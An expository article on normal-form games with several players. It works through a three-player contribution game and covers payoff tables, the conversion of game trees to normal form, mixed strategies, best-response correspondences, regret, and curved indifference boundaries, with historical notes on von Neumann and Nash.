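# Normal-form games with several players: actions, payoffs and best responses

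## What does a normal-form game specify?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers act and the result for each depends on what all of them do. A normal-form game, also called a strategic-form game, specifies who the players are, what each can choose, and what each gets from every combination of choices. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) also describes two other ways to represent a game. The extensive form is a tree of moves that shows who acts when and what they know at the time. The coalition form records only what each group of players could obtain together.

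### The definition

A normal-form game consists of:

- a finite set of k players, numbered 1 to k;
- for each player i, a nonempty set A_i, whose members are the actions open to that player;
- for each player i, a payoff function u_i, which assigns a real number to every action profile.

An action profile a = (a_1, ..., a_k) lists one action for each player. The set of all profiles is the product A = A_1 × ... × A_k, so each payoff function maps A to the real numbers. Evaluating all k functions at the same profile gives the payoff profile u(a) = (u_1(a), ..., u_k(a)). Notation varies; *Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017), for example, uses one function that returns all k payoffs, which carries the same information as k separate functions. A game is finite when every action set is finite.

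Taking the set of profiles to be the product of the players' action sets assumes that every combination of actions is possible, so no player's choice removes an option from another. Many situations break this assumption as first described. For example, if two drivers want the only free parking space, they cannot both park there. The usual fix is to redefine each driver's action as "try to take the space". Every combination of attempts is then possible, and the payoffs reflect who gets the space or whether the cars collide. If one player's options really do depend on what the others choose, the situation requires a more general definition of a game. The assumption concerns only which combinations are possible, not how likely they are, so two friends who always turn up at the same café satisfy it as long as each could have gone somewhere else.

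Every action set must be nonempty. If any player had no actions, the product of the action sets would be empty, so there would be no action profiles to assign payoffs to. A player may have exactly one action, in which case they have no choice to make but still receive payoffs.

Player i's payoff function u_i takes the whole profile as its argument, although player i controls only the entry a_i. This dependence on the other players' actions makes the object a game. If every u_i depended on a_i alone, the players would face k decision problems that they could solve separately.

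A normal-form game does not specify when players move. Nachbar suggests thinking of an interaction outside time, in which each player acts without knowing what the others have done. Players can choose on different days, as bidders do when they post sealed bids, provided that nobody sees another's choice before making their own. The definition also does not specify how players choose. Theorists add that separately, through solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium.

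### A contribution game for three players

Three players decide separately whether to contribute to a joint project (C) or not (N). Contributing costs 1. If at least two players contribute, the project succeeds and everyone receives 3, including any player who did not contribute. If fewer than two contribute, nobody receives anything and a lone contributor loses the 1.

Here k = 3 and each action set is {C, N}, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 action profiles. Let m(a) be the number of players who contribute at profile a, and let square brackets stand for 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false. Then the payoff functions are

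u_i(a) = 3 · [m(a) ≥ 2] − [a_i = C].

A payoff table for three players needs a third dimension, so the game is usually shown as one table for each action of player 3. In each table, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column. Each entry lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

If player 3 contributes (C):

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: N |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
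| **Player 1: N** | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, −1 |

If player 3 does not contribute (N):

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: N |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: N** | 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

At (C,C,N) the project succeeds, so players 1 and 2 each get 3 − 1 = 2 and player 3 gets 3. At (C,C,C) all three get 2, because player 3's contribution lowers their own payoff by 1 without raising anyone else's. At (C,N,N) player 1 contributes but the project fails, so the payoff profile is (−1,0,0). At (N,N,N) no one contributes and everyone gets 0.

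The tables also show why a payoff function has to depend on every player's action. If player 1 chooses N, the payoff is 3 when both other players contribute and 0 otherwise. If player 1 chooses C, it is 2 when at least one other player contributes and −1 when neither does. Both the payoff from each action and which action is better for player 1 therefore depend on what the other two players do.

A general game with three players and two actions each has 24 separate payoff numbers, three for each of eight profiles. This game needs only six, because every player's payoff depends in the same way on their own action and on how many of the others contribute. When zero, one or two others contribute, a contributor gets −1, 2 and 2 respectively, and a non-contributor gets 0, 0 and 3. Swapping the players' names therefore leaves the game unchanged. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a symmetry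 of a game more generally as a rearrangement of the players' actions that takes all the actions of one player to actions of a single player, with each player's payoff at a profile equal to the corresponding player's payoff at the rearranged profile.

### Coalitions, and where the definition came from

At Göttingen in 1926, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how one of n players in a given game must play to get the most favourable result. In his 1928 paper on parlour games, "Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele", he answered this question for two players whose payoffs always sum to zero. He also treated zero-sum games with three players, which differ in that two players can join forces against the third.

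Von Neumann resumed the work in 1940–41 and, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, turned it into a book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in 1944. They wanted to address economic problems such as exchange between two or more people, monopoly, oligopoly and free competition. They wanted more than an analogy with games; typical problems of economic behaviour were to become "strictly identical with the mathematical notions of suitable games of strategy". Nash found the term "normal form" in the book.

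For games with many players, their theory studied coalitions. Suppose the players in the contribution game can pool their payoffs and share them out. Each group can then guarantee itself a certain total, whatever the other players do. A single player can guarantee 0 by not contributing. Any two players can guarantee 4 by both contributing, since the project then succeeds and each keeps 2. All three together can reach 7 by having exactly two of them contribute. These totals are the game in coalition form. They are used to study which groups will form and how they will divide the proceeds, but they leave out which action each player takes.

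In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, John Nash (1950) defined a game by a finite set of pure strategies for each player, which are the members of A_i, and a definite set of payments to the players for each combination of strategies. Nash's 1951 paper expressed the payments as a payoff function for each player, which matches the definition above for finite games, apart from notation. Neither version requires payoffs to sum to zero or limits the number of players. The two papers also introduced the equilibrium point, now called the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best available against those of the others. Axtell, in *The Nash Equilibrium*, sees the advance in this generality. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered different solutions for different kinds of game, while Nash's concept applied to zero-sum and other games alike, with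 any number of players.

Nash described his non-cooperative theory as resting on the absence of coalitions, with each participant acting independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". A cooperative game, in his usage, also consists of players, pure strategies and payoffs, so the same table can serve both theories. But its players may talk, form coalitions and rely on an umpire to enforce their agreements. In the cooperative version of the contribution game, players 1 and 2 can sign a contract to contribute and guarantee themselves a payoff of 2 each. In the non-cooperative version they may still both contribute, but without a contract each needs their own reason to do so. A game is called non-cooperative because agreements cannot be enforced, whether or not the players behave selfishly.

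Nash thought his theory could also cover agreements. He proposed to model the negotiation as a larger non-cooperative game, in which offers and replies are moves, and to use that game's equilibrium to find the value of the cooperative game. By 1951 he had done this for all finite two-person cooperative games and for some special games with more players. He also thought it needlessly restrictive to assume that payoffs can be transferred between players, or even that one player's payoff can be compared with another's. The totals of 4 and 7 above depend on that assumption. The non-cooperative definition does not need it, because it never adds one player's payoff to another's.

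The difficulty then becomes finding a convincing model of the bargaining. Bargaining takes place over time, and each side sees the other's offer before answering it.

### From a game tree to a table

In the contribution game, each player moves once and learns nothing beforehand, so their only decision is which action to choose. In a game with several moves, an action is what a player does at one point in the game, while a strategy is a complete plan, with one action for every point at which the player might have to act. For example, a winning strategy in a chess-like game guarantees a win to the player who uses it, according to the glossary of *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012). No single move could do that, because the player needs a reply to whatever the opponent tries.

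The exact definition starts with the game tree. Each branching point is labelled with the player who moves there, each branch with an action, and each endpoint with a payoff for every player. Branching points that a player cannot tell apart, because the player has not seen some earlier move, form an information set, and the same actions must be available at all of them. A strategy for player i assigns one available action to each of player i's information sets. Once every player has a strategy, the strategies together determine a single path from the root of the tree to an endpoint. To convert the tree into a normal-form game, which Hedges calls normalisation, we use each player's set of strategies as that player's action set and give each combination of strategies the payoffs at the endpoint it leads to.

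A two-move variant of the contribution game shows the recipe at work. Player 3 has left, and the project still needs two contributions. Player 1 decides first. Player 2 sees that decision and then decides. The tree has four endpoints:

- both contribute, with payoffs (2,2);
- only player 1 contributes, (−1,0);
- only player 2 contributes, (0,−1);
- neither contributes, (0,0).

Player 1 has one information set, so they have two plans, C (contribute) and N (do not contribute). Player 2 has two information sets, one after C and one after N, so they have 2 × 2 = 4 plans. In the table below, each of player 2's plans is labelled with the action after C followed by the action after N. For example, CN means that player 2 contributes if player 1 has contributed and does not otherwise.

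| | CC | CN | NC | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Player 1: N** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each of player 2's plans specifies an action after C and an action after N, but player 1 will choose only one of the two, so some payoffs repeat. CC and CN differ only in what player 2 would do after N, so if player 1 plays C, both plans lead to the same endpoint and have the same payoff entry.

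If player 2 could not see player 1's move, the two points at which player 2 acts would form a single information set. Player 2's reply could not depend on what player 1 did, so player 2 would have only two plans, "contribute" and "do not contribute". The table would have only the columns CC and NN.

Complete plans are awkward to calculate with, even in small games. Nash's 1951 paper includes a simplified three-player poker game, which he solved with the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Each player holds one card, high or low, and they bet in rotation. The game has a single equilibrium, worth −0.147 to the player who acts first, −0.096 to the second and 0.243 to the third. To find it, Nash worked with the probability of each action in each situation rather than with the normal form, because different random mixtures of complete plans can produce exactly the same behaviour.

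### What the table leaves out

A table does not record the order of moves. The two-column game just described could come from a tree in which player 1 moves first and player 2 does not see the move, from a tree in which player 2 moves first and player 1 does not see the move, or from two people writing down their choices at the same moment. The table also does not record what players know when they move. In the four-column table, each of player 2's plans specifies a response to each of player 1's moves, but the same table could describe a game in which player 2 chooses among four actions without seeing player 1's move.

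Game theorists have long disputed whether anything of strategic importance is lost in this way. *The normal form is not sufficient* describes the traditional view as a "sufficiency of the normal form principle", which holds that everything needed to analyse and solve a game tree is already in its normal form. The usual defence, which the game theorist Roger Myerson attributed to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that players lose nothing by choosing their whole plans at the outset, simultaneously and independently. A complete plan already specifies a response to anything a player might learn, so carrying it out requires no further decisions.

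In the four-column table, the pair in which player 1 does not contribute and player 2 plans NN is a Nash equilibrium, but a questionable one. Player 1 gets 0 and would get −1 by contributing, while player 2 gets 0 and cannot do better against N. The equilibrium depends on player 2 planning to refuse even after player 1 has contributed, when player 2 would get 0 by refusing and 2 by contributing. A player 1 who works backwards from the end of the tree would expect player 2 to contribute in return, and so would contribute. Reinhard Selten formalized this reasoning as a requirement in 1965. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree, including parts that play never reaches. Only the pair of C and CN meets this requirement. Because the requirement refers to parts of the tree, it seems that the table cannot express it.

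In this example, defenders of the table can rule out NN without seeing the tree. CN gives player 2 at least as much as NN in both rows, and more in the row where player 1 contributes, so anyone who discards plans that are never better and sometimes worse than another plan will discard NN. Eric van Damme proved a general result in 1984 that also supports the defenders, which Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger recount in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*. It concerns proper equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that Myerson had defined using only the table. Every proper equilibrium of a table induces, in every tree with that table, an equilibrium that respects backward reasoning.

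One decision problem can often be drawn as several game trees. Someone who first chooses between stopping and going on, and then at once between left and right, faces the same problem as someone who chooses among stop, left and right in a single step. Theorists call such redrawings inessential transformations, and two trees are related by them exactly when they have the same reduced normal form. This is the table that remains after merging any plans of a player that give everyone the same payoffs whatever the others do. Yet a subgame-perfect equilibrium of one tree can stop being subgame-perfect after such a redrawing. Theorists who regard the redrawings as mere changes of framing see this as a fault in the concepts that depend on the tree, and it led many of them to give the reduced table priority.

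Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger themselves add a difficulty for that position. In their example player 1 can stop, ending the game at w1, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, ending it at w2, or continue. If both have continued, player 1 moves again and ends the game at w3 by stopping or at w4 by continuing. Player 1 has two decisions and so four complete plans, but the two that begin with stopping always lead to w1. Merging them leaves this table, with endpoints in place of payoffs:

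| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops at once** | w1 | w1 |
| **Player 1 continues, then stops** | w2 | w3 |
| **Player 1 continues both times** | w2 | w4 |

No tree has this table as its full normal form. Player 1 has three plans and player 2 has two, and a player who decided at two points would have at least four, so each player can decide at only one point. If player 1 moves first and there are four endpoints, one of player 1's three actions must lead to player 2's decision and the other two must end the game. The table would then have two rows that do not vary with player 2's plan, but it has only one. If player 2 moves first, one column must have the same entry in every row, and neither column does. Recovering the original tree requires knowing which plans were merged.

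The example depends on keeping track of endpoints. Once payoffs replace them, any table belongs to some tree, if only the trivial one in which all players choose simultaneously from the listed plans. So the result does not refute the view that only payoffs matter. It does show that two entries can have equal payoffs either because they are the same endpoint or because two different endpoints happen to be worth the same, and a table of payoffs does not distinguish these cases. *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* makes a related argument against the reduction, using models in which populations evolve or learn. In the four-column table, CC and CN earn player 2 the same as long as player 1 contributes, so a learner gains nothing by moving from one to the other. A small arbitrary change to the eight entries would make one of them pay more. Changing the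 payoffs at the tree's four endpoints cannot do this, because both entries change together. Tables that come from trees therefore normally have properties that are exceptional among tables in general.

Much of the later work takes a position between these two views. Game trees with the same reduced normal form can differ in their information sets and subgames, but Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) showed in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* that patterns of ties in the table reflect such structures. One of the three axioms in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) requires any solution of a game tree's normal form to contain a strategy profile equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree, the kind of equilibrium in van Damme's theorem. This approach still solves the table, but the tree helps decide what counts as a solution.

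## How are the other players written down, and what is a best response to them?

In the contribution game, player 1 can judge whether to contribute only by comparing the payoffs from each choice while the actions of players 2 and 3 stay the same. Game theorists often vary one player's action while holding the others fixed, and they use a shorthand for this.

### Everyone except player i

Deleting player i's entry from an action profile a = (a_1, ..., a_k) leaves the opponent profile a_-i. With three players, a_-2 is the pair (a_1, a_3). The set of all opponent profiles is A_-i, the product of all the action sets except A_i. In the contribution game, A_-1 consists of (C,C), (C,N), (N,C) and (N,N), with player 2's action first. Some papers write the −i as a superscript. *Reinforcement learning with restrictions on the action set* (Bravo and Faure, 2013) does this and explains it as excluding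 player i.

The expression (a_i, a_-i) stands for the full profile in which player i plays a_i and the others play a_-i. Although a_i is written first, by convention it takes the i-th place in the profile. Suppose player 1 contributes and player 3 does not, so that a_-2 = (C,N). If player 2 chooses N, then (N, a_-2) is the profile (C,N,N), where player 1 loses 1. Read literally, (N, a_-2) would be (N,C,N), where player 2 loses 1 instead. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, call the usual notation a "slight abuse", and most authors accept it because it keeps formulas short.

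In 1951, Nash instead wrote (s; t_i) for the complete profile s with player i's strategy replaced by t_i, which is (t_i, s_-i) in the −i notation. Replacements can be chained, so (s; t_i; r_j) changes only the strategies of players i and j. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, write s[i→x] for replacing player i's strategy with x. Nash's notation suits the question of whether player i would gain by departing from a given profile, because that profile includes i's current strategy, while the −i notation requires only the others' actions and so suits the question of what player i should do in the first place.

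The symbol −i refers to a group of players, not to a single player. The group has no payoff function, and its members do not choose a_-i together. Players 2 and 3 are "opponents" of player 1, but each has their own payoffs, and when player 1 contributes, each would rather stay out and have the other contribute. Player 3 also belongs to two such groups, −1 and −2. People who learn the notation from two-player games easily miss that −i is a group, because in those games −1 is just player 2. The word "opponent" also does not imply hostility, since the other players would still be opponents in this sense if everyone's payoffs were identical.

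### Mixed strategies and expected payoffs

A mixed strategy σ_i gives each action a_i in A_i a probability σ_i(a_i), and these probabilities sum to 1. The set of all player i's mixed strategies is Δ(A_i). Nash pictured this set as a simplex whose corners are the pure actions. It is a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each pure action is also a mixed strategy, one that gives that action probability 1. A mixed profile σ = (σ_1, ..., σ_k) lists one mixed strategy for each player, and σ_-i lists the mixed strategies of everyone except player i.

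Nachbar distinguishes three ways to understand these probabilities, and the calculations are the same in all three. A player may actually randomize. For example, a captain of the submarine USS Lapon reportedly rolled dice so that a pursuer could not predict the sharp turns he made to check whether he was being followed. The probabilities may instead be frequencies in a population, where many people take the role of player i and each probability is the share of them who choose that action. Or they may express other players' uncertainty about a player who does not randomize.

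Because the players draw their actions independently, the probability of an action profile is the product of the probabilities of its entries. Player i's expected payoff adds up the payoffs at all profiles, weighted by these products:

u_i(σ) = Σ_a u_i(a) · σ_1(a_1) · σ_2(a_2) · ... · σ_k(a_k).

In the contribution game, let x_i be the probability that player i contributes. If player 1 contributes, the project succeeds unless both others abstain. The chance that at least one of them contributes is x_2 + x_3 − x_2·x_3, so player 1's expected payoff is

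u_1(C, σ_-1) = 3·(x_2 + x_3 − x_2·x_3) − 1.

If player 1 abstains, the project needs both of the others, and the expected payoff is

u_1(N, σ_-1) = 3·x_2·x_3.

When each of the other two players contributes with probability 0.5, player 1's expected payoff is 3 · 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 from contributing and 3 · 0.25 = 0.75 from abstaining. If player 1 also mixes, their expected payoff is the average of these two numbers with weights x_1 and 1 − x_1.

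The same averaging works in every finite game. Collecting the terms of the sum according to player i's own action gives

u_i(σ_i, σ_-i) = Σ_{a_i} σ_i(a_i) · u_i(a_i, σ_-i),

so with the others' mixtures fixed, player i's expected payoff is a weighted average of what the pure actions earn. Mathematicians say that u_i is linear in σ_i. It is linear in each other player's mixture too, as long as the remaining mixtures stay fixed, and Nash defined the payoffs of mixed profiles by this property: there is exactly one way to extend the payoff function from pure to mixed profiles that is linear in each player's mixture.

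The function is generally not linear in several mixtures at once. When player 1 abstains, the project succeeds with probability x_2·x_3. This is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and 1 when both are 1, but only 1/4 when both are 1/2. In a two-player game, the payoffs of player i's pure actions are still linear in the opponent's mixture, because there is only one opponent. With three or more players, these payoffs involve products of the opponents' probabilities, and much of what is special about larger games follows from those products.

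They also show why a list of mixtures differs from a probability distribution over A_-i. Player 1 can describe the mixtures of players 2 and 3 with two numbers, x_2 and x_3. A distribution over the four opponent profiles takes three, since the fourth probability must bring the total to 1. Nachbar counts dimensions in the same way for a two-player game and adds that, strictly speaking, a list of mixtures is not a distribution over profiles but generates one by multiplication. Most distributions cannot arise this way. If players 2 and 3 each flip their own coin, each of the four opponent profiles has probability 1/4. If they both follow one shared coin, (C,C) and (N,N) have probability 1/2 each and the other two never occur, although each player still contributes half the time. The gap grows quickly with the number of players. For ten opponents with two actions each, describing the mixtures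 takes 10 numbers, while a general distribution over their joint actions takes 1,023. In what follows, σ_-i always means independent mixtures; a belief that allows for a shared coin is a distribution over A_-i.

### The best-response correspondence

A best response for player i to σ_-i is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against σ_-i. The set of all of them is

BR_i(σ_-i) = { σ_i in Δ(A_i) : u_i(σ_i, σ_-i) ≥ u_i(τ_i, σ_-i) for every τ_i in Δ(A_i) }.

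Pure actions count as mixtures, so the definition of a best response also covers opponents who play pure actions. It holds the other players' behaviour fixed, ignoring how they might react, and does not depend on player i's current strategy.

BR_i returns a set because several strategies can tie for the highest payoff. In the four-column table for the two-move contribution game, for example, the plans CC and CN are both best responses for player 2 when player 1 contributes. Mathematicians call a rule that assigns a set to each input a correspondence, to distinguish it from a function, which assigns a single value. Software that returns a single answer has to break the tie. In a programming notebook by Oyama, both of a player's actions are best responses to an opponent who chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, and by default the program returns the one with the lower index.

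In any game where a player's best action depends on what the others do, two actions must tie for best against some mixture. Expected payoffs change gradually with the opponents' probabilities, so between a mixture where one action is best and a mixture where another is best, there must be one where two actions tie for best. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, Nachbar considers an opponent who plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 1/2. Rock and scissors each yield 1/6 against this mixture and paper yields −1/3, so the best responses are rock, scissors and every mixture of the two.

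In a finite game, a player always has a best response, because at least one of the finitely many actions must have the highest expected payoff and, as the next subsection proves, no mixture can exceed it. With infinitely many actions, there may be no highest payoff. Milchtaich's *Best-Response Equilibrium* proposes a generalized notion of equilibrium for this case.

The players' best-response correspondences combine into a joint one, BR(σ) = BR_1(σ_-1) × ... × BR_k(σ_-k). Bravo and Faure use it to write the condition for a Nash equilibrium as σ ∈ BR(σ). Players who keep revising their actions, each responding to what the others did last, may never reach an equilibrium. For example, suppose the two-player version of the contribution game, with simultaneous choices, starts at (C,N). Player 1's best response to N is N, and player 2's best response to C is C. If both switch at once, they arrive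 at (N,C), and the same reasoning takes them back to (C,N). They cycle forever, although (C,C) and (N,N) are both equilibria.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that this is typical of two-player random potential games, in which a single randomly drawn function captures every player's gain from changing their own action. With two players and enough actions, simultaneous best responses almost always end in a two-step cycle of this kind, and their bound implies that reaching it takes at most 16 steps with probability 99%. With three or more players, their simulations mostly settled on a Nash equilibrium, and did so more reliably when players had more actions.

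### Which mixtures are best responses?

The definition of BR_i compares a mixture with infinitely many others, but Nash reduced this to a comparison among finitely many actions. The support of a mixture is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. By the support condition, σ_i is a best response to σ_-i exactly when every action in its support is a best response to σ_-i.

To prove it, hold σ_-i fixed and write v(a_i) for the expected payoff of the pure action a_i. Let v* be the largest of these numbers. The mixture's payoff is the average of the v(a_i) with weights σ_i(a_i), and since the weights sum to 1, it equals

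u_i(σ_i, σ_-i) = v* − Σ_{a_i} σ_i(a_i) · (v* − v(a_i)).

Each term in the sum is an action's probability multiplied by its shortfall from the best action. Neither factor can be negative, so no mixture earns more than v*. At least one pure action earns v*, so v* is the highest payoff that player i can get with any strategy. The mixture earns v* exactly when every term is zero, which is the support condition that each action has either probability 0 or shortfall 0.

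von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, gives the proof in this form for two players and notes that it works for any number. Additional opponents change only how v(a_i) depends on their probabilities. Once those probabilities are fixed, the v(a_i) are just a list of numbers, and the argument does not need to know where they came from.

One of von Stengel's examples shows what the condition allows and rules out. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each entry lists player 1's payoff first.

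| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Suppose player 2 plays Right with probability 2/3. Top then yields 3, while Middle and Bottom both yield 4. Player 1's best responses are all the mixtures that leave out Top, with Middle and Bottom in any proportion. These include playing Middle for certain, so a best response need not use every action that is best.

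Player 1 does equally well with any mix of Middle and Bottom. But for the two players' strategies to form an equilibrium, player 2 must also be willing to mix, and so must get the same payoff from both columns. This requires player 1 to play Middle with probability 3/5 and Bottom with probability 2/5, which gives player 2 a payoff of 12/5 from either column. In a mixed equilibrium like this one, each player's probabilities are therefore determined by the other player's payoffs. Nachbar warns that a common error is to calculate the probabilities correctly but assign them to the wrong players.

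If player 2 plays Left and Right with equal probability instead, Top and Bottom each yield an expected payoff of 3. A mixture of the two is not a best response, because Middle yields 3.5. For a mixture to be a best response, all the actions in its support must yield the same expected payoff, and no other action may yield more.

A mixture can never beat the best pure action when the opponents' behaviour is fixed, but players randomize mainly because opponents may adapt to a predictable player. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who plays all three actions with equal probability, but it loses every round to an opponent who notices and plays paper. Randomizing equally among the three guarantees an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does, and no pure action can guarantee that.

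The support condition also implies that the best-response set consists of all mixtures of the best pure actions. With three actions, the mixtures form a triangle, and the best-response set is a corner, an edge or the whole triangle. With two actions, it is the first action alone, the second action alone, or every mixture of the two.

### Regret and approximate best responses

Computer programs, and people, often find strategies that are only nearly best. Regret measures how far a strategy falls short. At a profile σ, player i's regret is the most they could gain by changing only their own strategy:

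r_i(σ) = max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, σ_-i) − u_i(σ).

Taking the maximum over pure actions is enough, because no mixture does better than the best pure action. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when σ_i is a best response. For ε ≥ 0, σ_i is an ε-best response if player i's regret is at most ε.

The regret is also the sum subtracted from v* in the proof above, so it is the average shortfall of the actions in a mixture, weighted by their probabilities. A mixture can therefore have low regret even if it includes a poor action, provided that action's probability is low enough. For example, when players 2 and 3 each contribute with probability 0.5, player 1 earns 0.5 more by contributing than by abstaining. If player 1 contributes with probability 0.9, the regret is 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05. This mixture is a 0.05-best response, although abstaining is only a 0.5-best response on its own. The support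 condition therefore fails for approximate best responses.

Martin and Sandholm describe two standard ways to combine the players' regrets into a measure of how far a whole profile is from equilibrium. One is the largest regret of any player, and the other is the sum of all the regrets, which researchers call "exploitability" or "NashConv". For k players, the sum is between 1 and k times the largest regret, so either measure is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. At (C,N,N) in the contribution game, player 1 could save 1 by not contributing, and players 2 and 3 could each gain 2 by joining in. The largest regret is 2 and the sum is 5. Each regret is calculated with the other two players' actions fixed, so the sum does not show what would happen if everyone changed at once.

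A player with low regret could gain little by switching strategies, but their strategy may still be far from any best response. When two actions earn almost the same payoff, choosing the slightly worse one for certain gives a tiny regret, even if the only best response is to choose the other for certain.

### When is it best to contribute?

If the others choose pure actions, the payoff tables show that player 1's best response is to contribute if and only if one of the other two does.

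If the others mix, subtracting the two expected payoffs gives player 1's gain from contributing:

u_1(C, σ_-1) − u_1(N, σ_-1) = 3·(x_2 + x_3 − 2·x_2·x_3) − 1.

The expression in parentheses equals x_2·(1 − x_3) + x_3·(1 − x_2), the chance that exactly one of the others contributes. That is the only case in which player 1's contribution makes a difference. It is then worth 3, and it costs 1 in every case. Contributing is a best response when

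x_2 + x_3 − 2·x_2·x_3 ≥ 1/3,

and abstaining is a best response when the left side is at most 1/3. At equality both are, and so is any mixture of them.

| x_2 | x_3 | Chance that exactly one contributes | Payoff from C | Payoff from N | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | N |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.08 | N |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | C |
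| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.97 | 2.43 | N |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | C |

Player 1's best response to player 2 depends on player 3. If player 3 never contributes, player 1 should contribute when x_2 is at least 1/3. If player 3 always contributes, player 1 should contribute only when x_2 is at most 2/3, because a higher x_2 makes player 1's contribution less likely to matter. Raising x_2 strengthens player 1's incentive to contribute when x_3 is below 0.5 and weakens it when x_3 is above 0.5. When x_3 is exactly 0.5, the chance that exactly one of the others contributes is 0.5 whatever player 2 does, so contributing is always better by 0.5.

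### Flat and curved boundaries

All the possible behaviour of players 2 and 3 fits in a square, with x_2 along one side and x_3 along the other. Player 1 is indifferent on the curve x_2 + x_3 − 2·x_2·x_3 = 1/3, which can also be written as

(1 − 2·x_2)·(1 − 2·x_3) = 1/3.

This is a hyperbola with two branches. One cuts off the corner (0, 0), running from (1/3, 0) through roughly (0.21, 0.21) to (0, 1/3). The other cuts off the corner (1, 1), running from (1, 2/3) through roughly (0.79, 0.79) to (2/3, 1). Abstaining is best in these two corners, where the others will probably both stay out or both contribute. Contributing is best in the band between them, which includes the centre of the square.

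Boundaries like these cannot occur against a single opponent, because the expected payoff of each pure action is then linear in the opponent's probabilities, so two actions tie where a linear equation holds. In von Stengel's example, player 2's mixtures form a line segment divided into three intervals. Top is best for player 1 when the probability of Right is at most 1/3, Middle when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Bottom when it is at least 2/3. Player 1's mixtures form a triangle, and a straight line divides the part where Left is best for player 2 from the part where Right is. In the three-action games of *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007), straight lines divide each triangle of mixtures into up to three regions. In two-player games with more actions, the boundaries lie on hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of straight lines and planes.

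If an action is a best response to two different mixtures of a single opponent, it is also a best response to every mixture in between, because the payoffs of all the actions average in the same way. The region in which an action is best is therefore convex, with no holes, dents or separate pieces. Against two independent opponents, the region may not be convex. Abstaining is best when neither of the others contributes and when both do, but not at the midpoint, where each contributes half the time. The region for contributing is not convex either. Contributing is a best response at (1/3, 0) and at (0, 1/3), but not halfway between them at (1/6, 1/6), where it earns about 0.17 less than abstaining.

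The curvature comes entirely from the opponents' independence. For a general distribution over the four opponent profiles, contributing is a best response for player 1 when (C,N) and (N,C) together have a probability of at least 1/3. This condition is linear, so its boundary is flat. But the distributions that independent players can produce form a curved surface inside the three-dimensional set of all distributions, and the hyperbola marks where that surface crosses the flat boundary.

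In a three-player game, the boundary is straight if the product x_2·x_3 drops out of the payoff difference. The boundary also depends on the cost of contributing. When the cost is 1.5 instead of 1, player 1 is indifferent where (1 − 2·x_2)·(1 − 2·x_3) = 0, which gives two straight lines crossing at the centre of the square. When the cost is 2, the hyperbola cuts off the other two corners, (1,0) and (0,1). Contributing is then best only in those corners, and the region for abstaining becomes a single band through the centre.

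At all three costs, the best response to the others' pure actions is to contribute exactly when one of the others does, so these responses don't determine the regions in the interior. *A Taxonomy of Best-Reply Multifunctions in 2x2x2 Trimatrix Games* (2007) shows that best responses to pure actions also don't determine the structure of the equilibrium set in games with three players and two actions each, although they do when there are only two players.

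González-Alcón, Borm and Hendrickx (2011), in *Nash Equilibria in 2×2×2 Trimatrix Games with Identical Anonymous Best-Replies*, report 13 essentially different types of best-response correspondence for a single player in a three-player game with two actions each. Three players therefore give 13³ = 2,197 combinations before accounting for symmetry. To keep the list manageable, they considered only games in which all three players respond in the same way and it does not matter which opponent takes which action. The contribution game is one of these. They still needed 17 classes, three of which are distinguished by the shape of the indifference curve.

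Adding player 1's own probability x_1 as a third dimension turns the square into a cube, in which player 1's best responses form a surface. In the contribution game, the surface lies on the bottom face, x_1 = 0, in the two corners where abstaining is best, and on the top face, x_1 = 1, above the band. Vertical walls along the hyperbola connect these parts, because every value of x_1 is a best response there. Each player has such a surface, and the equilibria are the points on all three. *Automated equilibrium analysis of 2 × 2 × 2 games* (Jahani and von Stengel, 2022) presents software that draws these surfaces and computes where they meet.

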